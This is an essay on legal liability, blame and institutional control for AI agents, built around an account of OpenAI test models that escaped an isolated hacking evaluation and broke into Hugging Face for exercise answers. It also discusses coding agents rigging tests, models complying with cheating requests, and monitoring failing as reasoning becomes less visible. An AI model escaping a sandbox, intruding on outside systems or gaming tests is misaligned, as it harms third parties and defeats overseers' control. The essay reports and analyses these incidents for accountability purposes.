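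The ruling is also provisional, because the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws and left open claims in tort and contract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the assistant out. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that a trade association had supported Amazon, citing "profound uncertainty" about when the company behind an agent is legally responsible for it. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue its customers, and the court noted that Amazon can still restrict them through its terms of service.

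The Canadian tribunal and the Ninth Circuit both treated the software as a tool, but with opposite results for the companies behind it. Air Canada had to pay because it was using the chatbot to deal with its customers. Perplexity had given its tool to customers, so the customers were the ones acting. A court that treats an AI agent as a tool can't blame the agent, but it still has to decide who was using the tool.

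### New rules in Europe and proposals in Congress

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles that software, including AI systems, is a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant can show that one is likely, the court presumes it. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This nearly directly contradicts Matthias, who thought that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

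Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. A company whose database an AI agent has erased therefore cannot claim under the directive. It has to rely on its contract and on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025.

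The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, is the proposal in the US Congress that most directly addresses unexpected AI behaviour. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would instead class AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law.

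### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the exercises, though nobody had told them to.

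METR later found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. Porcaro, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible.

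The harm seems to have been limited. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and software. The agents also downloaded private code and data and made some of it public. Ritti (2026) points out in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* that this raises separate questions about intellectual property.

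### Why intent is an obstacle

The CFAA applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue for damages under it, but only if they can show that the defendant violated it. Perplexity's argument would not help OpenAI much, since OpenAI was running the models for its own purposes and no customer was using them. If any person accessed Hugging Face's computers, it was OpenAI, but nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended this.

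A criminal court looks for a person's state of mind, so the models' own goals do not supply the missing intent, even if the models could count, on Dennett's account, as wanting the answers and believing that Hugging Face had them. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that is not human. A court also cannot simply treat the models as OpenAI's instruments. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* explains that someone who orders a dog to attack is guilty because of their own intent, but OpenAI gave no order to attack Hugging Face.

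Whether OpenAI's instructions came close enough to such an order depends on what the company could expect. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers someone who gives a vague goal to an agent with known hacking abilities. If the break-in was predictable, a court might decide that this person knowingly took part in it, especially if they had avoided finding out how the agent reached its goals, which lawyers call wilful blindness. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, intent is much harder to prove. OpenAI falls between these cases because it did tell its models to hack, but only inside the test.

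In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a CFAA provision on recklessness could overcome the obstacle. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. But under that provision, a person who recklessly causes damage must still have *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation, so the main difficulty remains.

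The precedents they cite have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and damaged them without further direction. The student may not have wanted the damage, but he had released the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), owners complained that a software update had damaged their cars, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

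Prosecutors have reason to try anyway, because in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise cases of hacking with AI. But such an order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove. In Britain, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of such harm should be a separate offence.

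### If an employee had done it

Weil, quoted by eNCA, observes that OpenAI would be liable if a human tester it employed had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the same exercises. The tester would have broken in intentionally, and so would have committed a wrong for which the company must answer. OpenAI might also face criminal charges. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

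OpenAI could have replied that the tester had gone beyond the job, but this would have been a rather weak defense, since the job was to hack things and the tester was trying to do it well. When AI agents take the tester's place, Hugging Face suffers the same intrusion and OpenAI stands to gain the same amount, but the legal claim lacks its first step because nobody with legal duties broke in.

This comparison makes a strong case for changing the law, though not necessarily for Weil's proposal of strict liability. A legislature could instead make companies liable for an AI agent's act whenever they would have been liable for the same act by an employee. Courts would still have to decide what the agent "intended", and the earlier sections give little reason to think this would be easy. Strict liability avoids that question, but it would also make companies pay for accidents for which no human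 employee would have been liable.

### The case in negligence

Lawyers think negligence is the more likely route, mainly because it doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a foreseeable harm of a kind that courts award damages for.

The facts are fairly bad for OpenAI on the question of care. It switched off safeguards while testing some of the most capable hacking models, and relied on isolation that failed. It has since promised stricter isolation and better monitoring of its tests, which at least shows that it could have done more. OpenAI can reply that a test of hacking ability is useless if the model refuses to hack, and that such tests help defenders prepare.

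Foreseeability is more difficult, and depends a good deal on how one describes the harm. Zhong and colleagues had shown in 2025 that coding agents cheat on tests, so it was foreseeable that a model would look for the answers. It was less obvious that hundreds of agents would break into another company to find them. Tokson points out that no AI agent was previously known to have escaped from a test and hacked outsiders. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems since April, but Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement.

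The excuse that such harm was unforeseeable will not work for long. Calo expects that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove foreseeability now that such incidents have begun. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Carelessness can even become a crime after repeated warnings. Just Security cites *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents, and a jury convicted one of their owners of murder. But criminal liability is hard to prove. Just Security also discusses the prosecution of Ford over fuel-tank fires in its Pinto cars, in which the jury acquitted the company although prosecutors argued that its executives had known of the danger.

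The last difficulty is that US courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. Hugging Face spent time and money containing and investigating the intrusion, but nobody was hurt and it found no lasting damage to its public platform. Ramakrishnan's proposal would help here, since breaking into a company's computers would be a serious wrong if a human did it.

### What followed

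Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead called for changes to the law and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The two companies were by then investigating the incident together, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to models for cyber defence. Not suing may have been sensible for Hugging Face, but liability deters carelessness only if somebody brings a claim, and a victim that works with the defendant may prefer to settle privately.

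On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. If the group can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The group filed the suit in a Californian state court, where AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the models acted on their own. Because the group was not the victim of the break-in, it may first have to show that it is entitled to sue.

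This case has an obvious defendant with plenty of money, but Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, warns that corporate liability does not cover agents without an owner. Proposals to register agents are meant to address this problem.

Public authorities can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who speak of "rogue" agents will end up making the company's defence for it.

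## Does calling AI an agent change whom people blame?

Timaite and Castelle warn about "agency washing", and Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue". Both groups assume that people blame a company less when they hear that its machine acted by itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, raises the same concern. Psychologists have begun to test this assumption, and so far the choice of words seems to matter less than what people learn about who made which decisions.

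### Changing only the words

Grammar can affect blame even when no machine is involved. Fausey and Boroditsky had participants read about an accident in which a candle set a tablecloth on fire. Those who read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, than those who read that "the candle toppled".

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a chatbot. In it, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", whose advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and led to one death. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the treatment. In the instrument version, Dr. A.I. was introduced as a company's creation, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the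 chatbot, the company and the patients on separate scales up to 100.

The average ratings hardly differed. The chatbot scored 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version, the patients 43 and 42, and the company 72 and 69. Petersen and Almor thought averages were a poor guide because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They used a regression suited to such uneven ratings, which also accounted for the students' experience with AI. In this analysis, students with little experience rated the chatbot as more responsible in the agent version (p = 0.032).

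Petersen and Almor also report that agent wording made students hold the company less responsible, especially the more experienced students, and they conclude that such language is dangerous. This result is shaky because the company's average responsibility rating actually rose with agent wording. The two regression coefficients behind the result also have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect shrinks or reverses with experience. In addition, only the agent version of the story calls the recommendation an error, so the versions differ in more than grammar. In both versions, students on average held the company more responsible than the chatbot.

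Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 815 participants in the United States, for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommender systems, in either human-like or more mechanical wording. One version described how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other described "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Human-like wording had little or no immediate effect on their answers. Another 97 of the 815 read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views of AI did change, so one sitting can be long enough to shift opinions.

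The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of background reading, whereas Petersen and Almor changed the story of the harm itself, as a newspaper might. Other evidence also suggests that agent wording can make people hold the machine more responsible. Epstein and colleagues found this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* when they described an image-making system as an artist instead of an artist's tool. In a 2025 dissertation, Petersen found it for good outcomes as well as bad ones. But people can hold several parties fully responsible at once, so a higher rating for the machine need not mean a lower one for its maker.

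### Giving the machine a mind, or a choice

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo changed more than the grammar. Some participants read that the AI was called Tony, had "situational awareness", could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Others read only about "the AI" or "the algorithm". Joo found that people blamed the AI more when they saw it as having a mind. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that they also held the human less accountable. The method may explain part of that shift, because participants had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility among five parties, so assigning more to the AI left less for the others. If a system really could make intentional decisions, blaming it more would not obviously be a mistake.

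Carro and Lagnado avoided the first problem in their five experiments by asking participants to rate each party separately on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants, who were British and American, read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one experiment, with about 160 participants, the researchers varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the method.

| What participants read | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
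|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the illegal method. This seems reasonable, because the user had only asked it to make money. But they blamed the AI less than they blamed a person. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack, blame for the human averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

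Another experiment, with 160 recruits, added the AI's developer. In one version the company had discovered the danger in testing but released the system anyway, and in the other it had skipped the tests. The developer's blame averaged 78 in the first version and about 82 in the second, well above the AI's 49 and 68. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings relative to the earlier experiment but hardly changed the AI's. People who blamed the AI were therefore still willing to blame its developer. However, the company had behaved badly in both versions, so we can't tell how people would judge a careful developer.

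In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's blame averaged 28, compared with 50 earlier. These averages come from different groups of participants, so the comparison is weaker than a direct test, but it suggests that a more technical description can also reduce how much people are blamed, even though it makes the machine sound less like a person.

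### Blaming the machine, or the nearest human

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses "moral outsourcing" to describe treating a system's decisions as its own, which shifts responsibility away from the people who built it. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite error, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

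One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation they also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in an emergency. A programmer is in a somewhat similar position if they approve hundreds of a coding agent's commands in a day and miss the one that deletes a database.

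Experiments on automated driving have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both it and the human made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. In research on AI driving assistants reported by PsyPost (2023), participants held the assistant partly responsible even though they regarded it as a tool.

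Results outside driving vary too. *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) asked 321 participants about decisions that humans and AI had made together. According to Carro and Lagnado, participants tended to hold the AI more responsible. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) generally found similar blame for AI systems, humans and companies, except that participants blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and no harm resulted. Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants were trying to avoid a responsibility gap, perhaps by looking for a human to blame once someone had been harmed.

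These studies don't establish a general tendency to blame either the machine or the human. They also don't show how common moral crumple zones are, because that depends on whether the blamed human could have prevented the harm. To test for one, researchers could give two human supervisors the same official role but only one of them enough time to intervene, and see whether people still blamed both equally.

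Blaming a machine can also protect a human relationship. Hohenstein and Jung found in 2020 that when online conversations went badly, people could blame the AI assisting them and so keep trusting each other. Shifting blame this way may be harmless in a chat between friends, but less so between a company and its customers.

### Delegating the dishonest part

The experiments described so far mostly measured how people judge events in a story. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people behave worse themselves when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine.

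About 95 per cent of people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had to write an explicit rule for every possible roll and about 50 per cent of those who trained the machine by choosing example data. Of those who only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 15 per cent chose honesty. A second experiment, in which 801 people could decide whether to delegate, gave very similar results for those who did.

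Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Choosing a vague instruction for this reason resembles wilful blindness. Setting a dial towards profit is only roughly comparable to reporting a false number, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead.

The vagueness seems to have mattered, rather than the use of a machine. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more of it from the AI.

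GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they had a financial incentive to comply. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective safeguard tested. These models are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The results on what people ask for are more likely to last, since they don't depend on how a particular model responds.

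### How to describe the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI said in July that its models were the intruders, news reports often described the models as acting alone. Moon's article for Engadget was headlined "OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own", and CBS News wrote that a model "went rogue". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected that this wording amounts to telling the public "it's not us to blame, it's the model". The security expert Marcus Hutchins thought the real story was how recklessly OpenAI had run and monitored its tests.

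The argument grew after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) in late August. The essay described three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) reports that Patel called two of the agents Philip and Alexander. The economist Christian Catalini replied that the models had not wanted to escape, and that people should look instead at the race between AI companies, which gives the companies a reason to neglect security.

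*Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprinted criticism by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also feared that such language would distract from lax testing and could encourage people to demand rights for software. Seth has good reason to object to statements that agents "died" or were "giddy with excitement", which imply life or feeling. But he also denied that they want things or figure things out, and said they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". This comparison is less helpful because agents, unlike water, can look for another route when they are blocked and exchange messages about how to get past the obstacle.

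Patel defended the essay by arguing that no one could make sense of the agents' behaviour without ideas such as intention and collaboration. Goedecke's *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026) made a more modest argument, close to Dennett's. People say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that the company has a mind, and similar language can help them predict what AI agents will do. Goedecke points out that some of OpenAI's agents planned while others carried out the plans, and that some refused to cooperate. This is easy to understand if the agents behave like people in a group. However, a human comparison can make almost any group behaviour look natural afterwards, so it should be tested by whether it predicts the next incident.

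Defenders of agent language also think avoiding it has its own dangers. In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Hurley (2026) quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who warns that people will expect these systems to be more passive and less capable than they are if they think of them only as tools. A security team that expected a passive tool might not prepare for a system that looked for stolen passwords. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* takes the middle position that AI companies are responsible for their models even though they do not fully control them.

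A writer can describe the agents as goal-seeking and still report what the company did wrong. Patel called AI training "kinda sloppy" and explained that OpenAI had trained a model to be extremely persistent and sometimes accidentally gave its models impossible tasks. Nguyen and colleagues put much more emphasis on decisions by people at the company. In their account, OpenAI saw agents using the internet against its rules in May, decided in June that an alert did not require it to stop, and resumed the tests on 7 July after agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. These decisions reflect just as badly on OpenAI whether or not the agents wanted anything. Purely mechanical language can hide such decisions too, if a company calls the whole episode a software bug.

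### Juries, investigators and the press

Unlike students reading one paragraph, jurors hear evidence from both sides, discuss it with one another and follow a judge's instructions. They also can't make an AI system pay, however much they blame it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* accounts for this by comparing how mock jurors divide the fault before and after the researchers remove the AI as an option.

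The victim's compensation can depend on who takes on the machine's share of the blame. In most US states, a victim who was partly at fault receives less compensation, and in many of them a victim who bears more than about half the fault receives nothing. A patient who had trusted a medical chatbot could lose the whole claim if jurors moved some of the machine's share to the patient, but might lose nothing if they moved it to the developer. There is some reason to expect jurors to move it to the developer, because Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

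The best evidence about investigators comes from the Hugging Face case. Public discussion of the inquiries often referred to rogue agents, but that language evidently didn't stop several authorities from opening investigations into OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues make the subtler claim that such language leads investigators to ask why a model behaved as it did, when they should ask what managers knew and decided. None of the experiments above tested this. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same case file, labelled "rogue agent" for one and "failed safety test" for the other, and compare which documents each group asked to see.

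The effect of press coverage is even harder to measure in a single session. Hou and colleagues' participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, while newspaper readers may see the same phrases for months. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could build up. Short news reports also omit facts, and much of the criticism of "went rogue" is about omissions, such as the alerts that OpenAI did not act on. Neither of the main wording experiments tested the effect of omitting such facts. A better experiment would vary both the wording and whether readers learn about the alerts. The alerts would probably affect blame more than the word "rogue", given how heavily Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that had ignored or skipped safety tests.

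## Do the ties that bind people to institutions also bind AI agents?

A trap works only on an animal that behaves as the trapper expects. In *Vogel's Net*, Gell (1996) repeats a West African epic singer's story about catching chimpanzees. A snare tightens when a frightened animal runs, but a chimpanzee in difficulty stops to think, so hunters set a thin thread that catches on its arm. The chimpanzee pulls gently to see what will happen, and a poisoned arrow falls on it. An antelope would have bolted and escaped. Gell, an anthropologist, sees a trap as a model of its prey as well as a weapon. A rat trap, for example, offers the kind of narrow, dark hole that rats like to explore, so someone who had only the trap could work out some of the rat's habits.

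*Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) applied this idea to software that captures people. Between 2011 and 2016, Seaver did fieldwork among American developers of music recommender systems. The chief scientist of one streaming company said its system just gave new listeners the hits, to get them "hooked", and adapted to their individual tastes later. Developers had once judged a recommender by how accurately it predicted users' ratings, but by the end of the fieldwork they mostly judged it by how long users stayed. Seaver describes infrastructure as "a trap in slow motion", which holds people while giving them what they need to live and act.

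Applying the idea of traps to institutions goes beyond the work of Gell and Seaver. Neither asked how institutions might capture algorithms, although Seaver's essay ends with a call to recapture traps and put them to new uses. The comparison is imperfect because institutions, unlike traps, usually benefit the people in them. But both depend on assumptions about the creatures they hold. A stranger who knew only that human societies have fines and prisons could infer that people want to keep their money and their freedom. If AI agents want neither, fines and prisons may not constrain them.

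### What holds people, and whether AI agents have it

At least six things keep people within institutions, and each requires something of the person it holds.

| What holds people | What it requires | Does an AI agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting identity | Others can recognise the same individual later | Only while the operator keeps the same name, model and notes |
| Property | Owning something that a court can take | No, although it may spend its operator's money |
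| Reputation | Gaining or losing by what others think | Its name can have a reputation, but the operator gains or loses by it |
| Fear of punishment | Expecting a loss and wanting to avoid it | It can predict a penalty, but may give it no weight |
| Dependence on others | Needing what they supply | Yes, for computing power, tools and permissions |
| Norms taken to heart | Holding back even when nobody would find out | To some extent, through training |

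Reputation and punishment both depend on identity. A contractor who deletes a client's tests has one body and usually one name, so the dismissal, the lawsuit and the gossip all affect the same person. With an AI agent, it is unclear whether the consequences should apply to the model, the run or the account. The model lasts, but thousands of customers may be running copies of it at once. A single run usually ends with its task. The account can last for years, but the operator can replace the model behind it overnight, so a customer who has used what seems to be the same agent for a year may have dealt with three different models.

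Dependence is the tie that applies most fully to AI agents. An employee who loses a job still has hands, friends and perhaps savings, but an agent without a server can do nothing. Revoking an agent's password can stop it even if it doesn't mind losing access, just as a prison wall holds a prisoner who isn't afraid of prison. But this power belongs to whoever supplies the server and the password, usually the operator and a few technology companies, and it works only as well as their security. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face with access that nobody had meant them to have.

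### A fine, a ban and a bad name

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to sell second-hand phones on an online marketplace under the name Marlow Phones. The firm tells the agent to make as much profit as it can, and the agent starts describing cracked phones as undamaged. The marketplace fines the account £2,000 and bans it, and buyers warn others. The next morning the firm starts the same model, with the same instructions, under another name.

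The fine comes out of the firm's bank account. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and if the firm has deleted the agent's notes, the new run starts with no record of it. A fine can still influence the agent beforehand if the agent knows about it and counts it as a cost, but then it works as a price. Suppose each lie earns an extra £60 and the marketplace catches one lie in fifty. A £2,000 fine then costs an average of £40 per lie, so an agent that cares only about profit will keep lying unless the fine rises above £3,000. Some human sellers make the same calculation, but others would be ashamed to.

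The ban applies only to the account name, so the same agent can return under a new one. The marketplace could ban the model instead, but this would shut out honest sellers who use it, and the firm could switch to another model. The firm does lose what the old account had built up, such as its sales history and search ranking, but this is worth almost nothing if new accounts are free and buyers trust them as readily as old ones. The marketplace can increase this loss by requiring a deposit from new accounts or ranking them low, though this also makes it somewhat harder for honest newcomers to start.

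Reputation warns other people and deters the person it belongs to from behaving badly. The warning might work better for AI models than for people. One seller's dishonesty reveals little about other sellers, but copies of a model share their tendencies, so one copy's conduct is evidence about the rest. But buyers can't easily tell whether a lie came from the model or from the firm's instructions. A bad reputation has no effect on the agent, so it can't deter it. If the name is changed, the reputation hurts the firm only if buyers can connect the new name with the old one.

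All three sanctions can therefore reach the firm if it can be found and has something to lose. Long before AI, traders escaped a company's debts by letting it fail and opening another. British courts can respond by disqualifying the director, who is harder to replace than the company. An anonymous operator, like the one behind the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer, escapes this sanction too, and proposals to register agents are mainly meant to make such operators identifiable.

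### Why the usual remedies may fail

Economists call it an agency problem when someone delegates work to an agent who has different interests and knows more about the job. The three usual remedies are incentives before the work starts, monitoring while it goes on and enforcement afterwards. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that all three may fail when the agent is an AI system.

Incentives rely on the agent's self-interest, as when a company gives its chief executive shares. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and maximise whatever people have programmed them to maximise. Developers might build agents that do care about money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an agent with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.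 Agency law exists largely to control such conflicts, so developers would be creating the kind of problem it is meant to solve just to make incentives work.

Kolt also thinks incentives address the wrong fault, because human agents often do harm out of disloyalty, while AI agents often do it out of incompetence. For example, a customer-service agent might meet an unfamiliar question and get the company's policy wrong. This explanation fits Air Canada's chatbot. It fits less well with coding agents that rig impossible tests, or with the models that broke into Hugging Face, since the break-in took considerable skill. Greed does not explain these cases either. The agents competently pursued the wrong goal, and neither a bonus nor a human-style training course would correct that.

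Monitoring is difficult even with human agents, because people often hire an agent for expertise they lack. AI agents are harder still to monitor because they work quickly and in large numbers, and some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors, which would solve the problem of scale, but the monitors could have the same faults as the agents they watch, and people might rely on them too much. Monitoring is also getting harder because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Even when a monitor detects misconduct, someone still has to act on it.

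Enforcement could mean ending the relationship, imposing a legal penalty or leaving the matter to social disapproval. Ending the relationship may be difficult if a firm depends on the agent too heavily to switch it off. The agent may also have created further agents, which someone would have to find and stop. A human agent, by contrast, can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Penalties and disapproval face the same obstacle as incentives. Kolt adds that designing an agent to value its freedom, so that the threat of losing it would work, would also give it a reason to resist being shut down.

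In a footnote, Kolt mentions the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's 1992 reply that companies raise a similar problem. The reply deserves more weight. Nobody can imprison a company, but the law still restrains companies, mainly because the people who run them care about money, careers and staying out of prison. The law can also make these people care about what their AI agents do. Another footnote cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that the producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to their reputations and could train their systems accordingly. Kolt's argument is therefore strong against punishing the agent but much weaker against punishing its operator or developer, and Kolt's own proposals include liability.

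An operator who is punished still has to find a way to control the agent. A manager who fears a fine can pass some of that fear on to staff, but has to control an AI agent by other means, such as narrower permissions, better instructions or a different model. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) therefore use agency law to identify the problems and computer science to find solutions.

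Some of these solutions start from what agents actually do. Gomez's combination of a written policy and a reporting channel, for example, did not require the agents to own anything or fear anyone. But a measure that suits one model may not suit another, as Zhong and colleagues found with the option to flag a task for a human. Agents' habits may also change with each new release, so a firm may have to study them again every time.

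### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why better instructions alone are unlikely to be enough. In economic theory, a principal could perfectly align an agent's interests with their own by writing a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify every fact. Even a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

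They compare such contracts with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour during training. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns a route in an empty room, and then someone puts a vase of water in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward does not depend on vases. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk round it, because the worker assumes an implied term against breaking things and has reasons to respect it. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation among employers, hear unpleasant remarks or feel guilty. These are largely the ties in the table above, and they let the two sides leave most of their agreement unwritten.

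The instructions for a coding agent are incomplete in the same way. A programmer who asks an agent to fix code rarely tells it not to delete the tests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use variations on their example to show why adding missing rules never makes the instructions complete. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients need urgently, perhaps the worker should ignore the vase, but perhaps not if the patients regard the vase as sacred and think that breaking it will anger the gods. The robot would need to predict which actions the community would condemn in each situation and count that condemnation against them, rather than follow a longer list of rules.

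They also draw a lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about work that is only partly measurable. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Likewise, it can be better to reward an AI system less strongly for the part of its task that is easy to measure. Whether a program passes its tests is much easier to measure than whether its code is in good order. This may help to explain why coding agents rig tests, although the experiments on rigging did not examine how developers had trained the models.

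One of their more speculative suggestions is to treat an agent's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of its aims. An agent whose aims are further from the human's has more to lose from correction, so it should be more reluctant to ask. But they admit that a strategic agent could ask only when it expected to hear what it wanted, and then the number of questions it asked would be weak evidence of its aims.

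### Training as the counterpart of conscience

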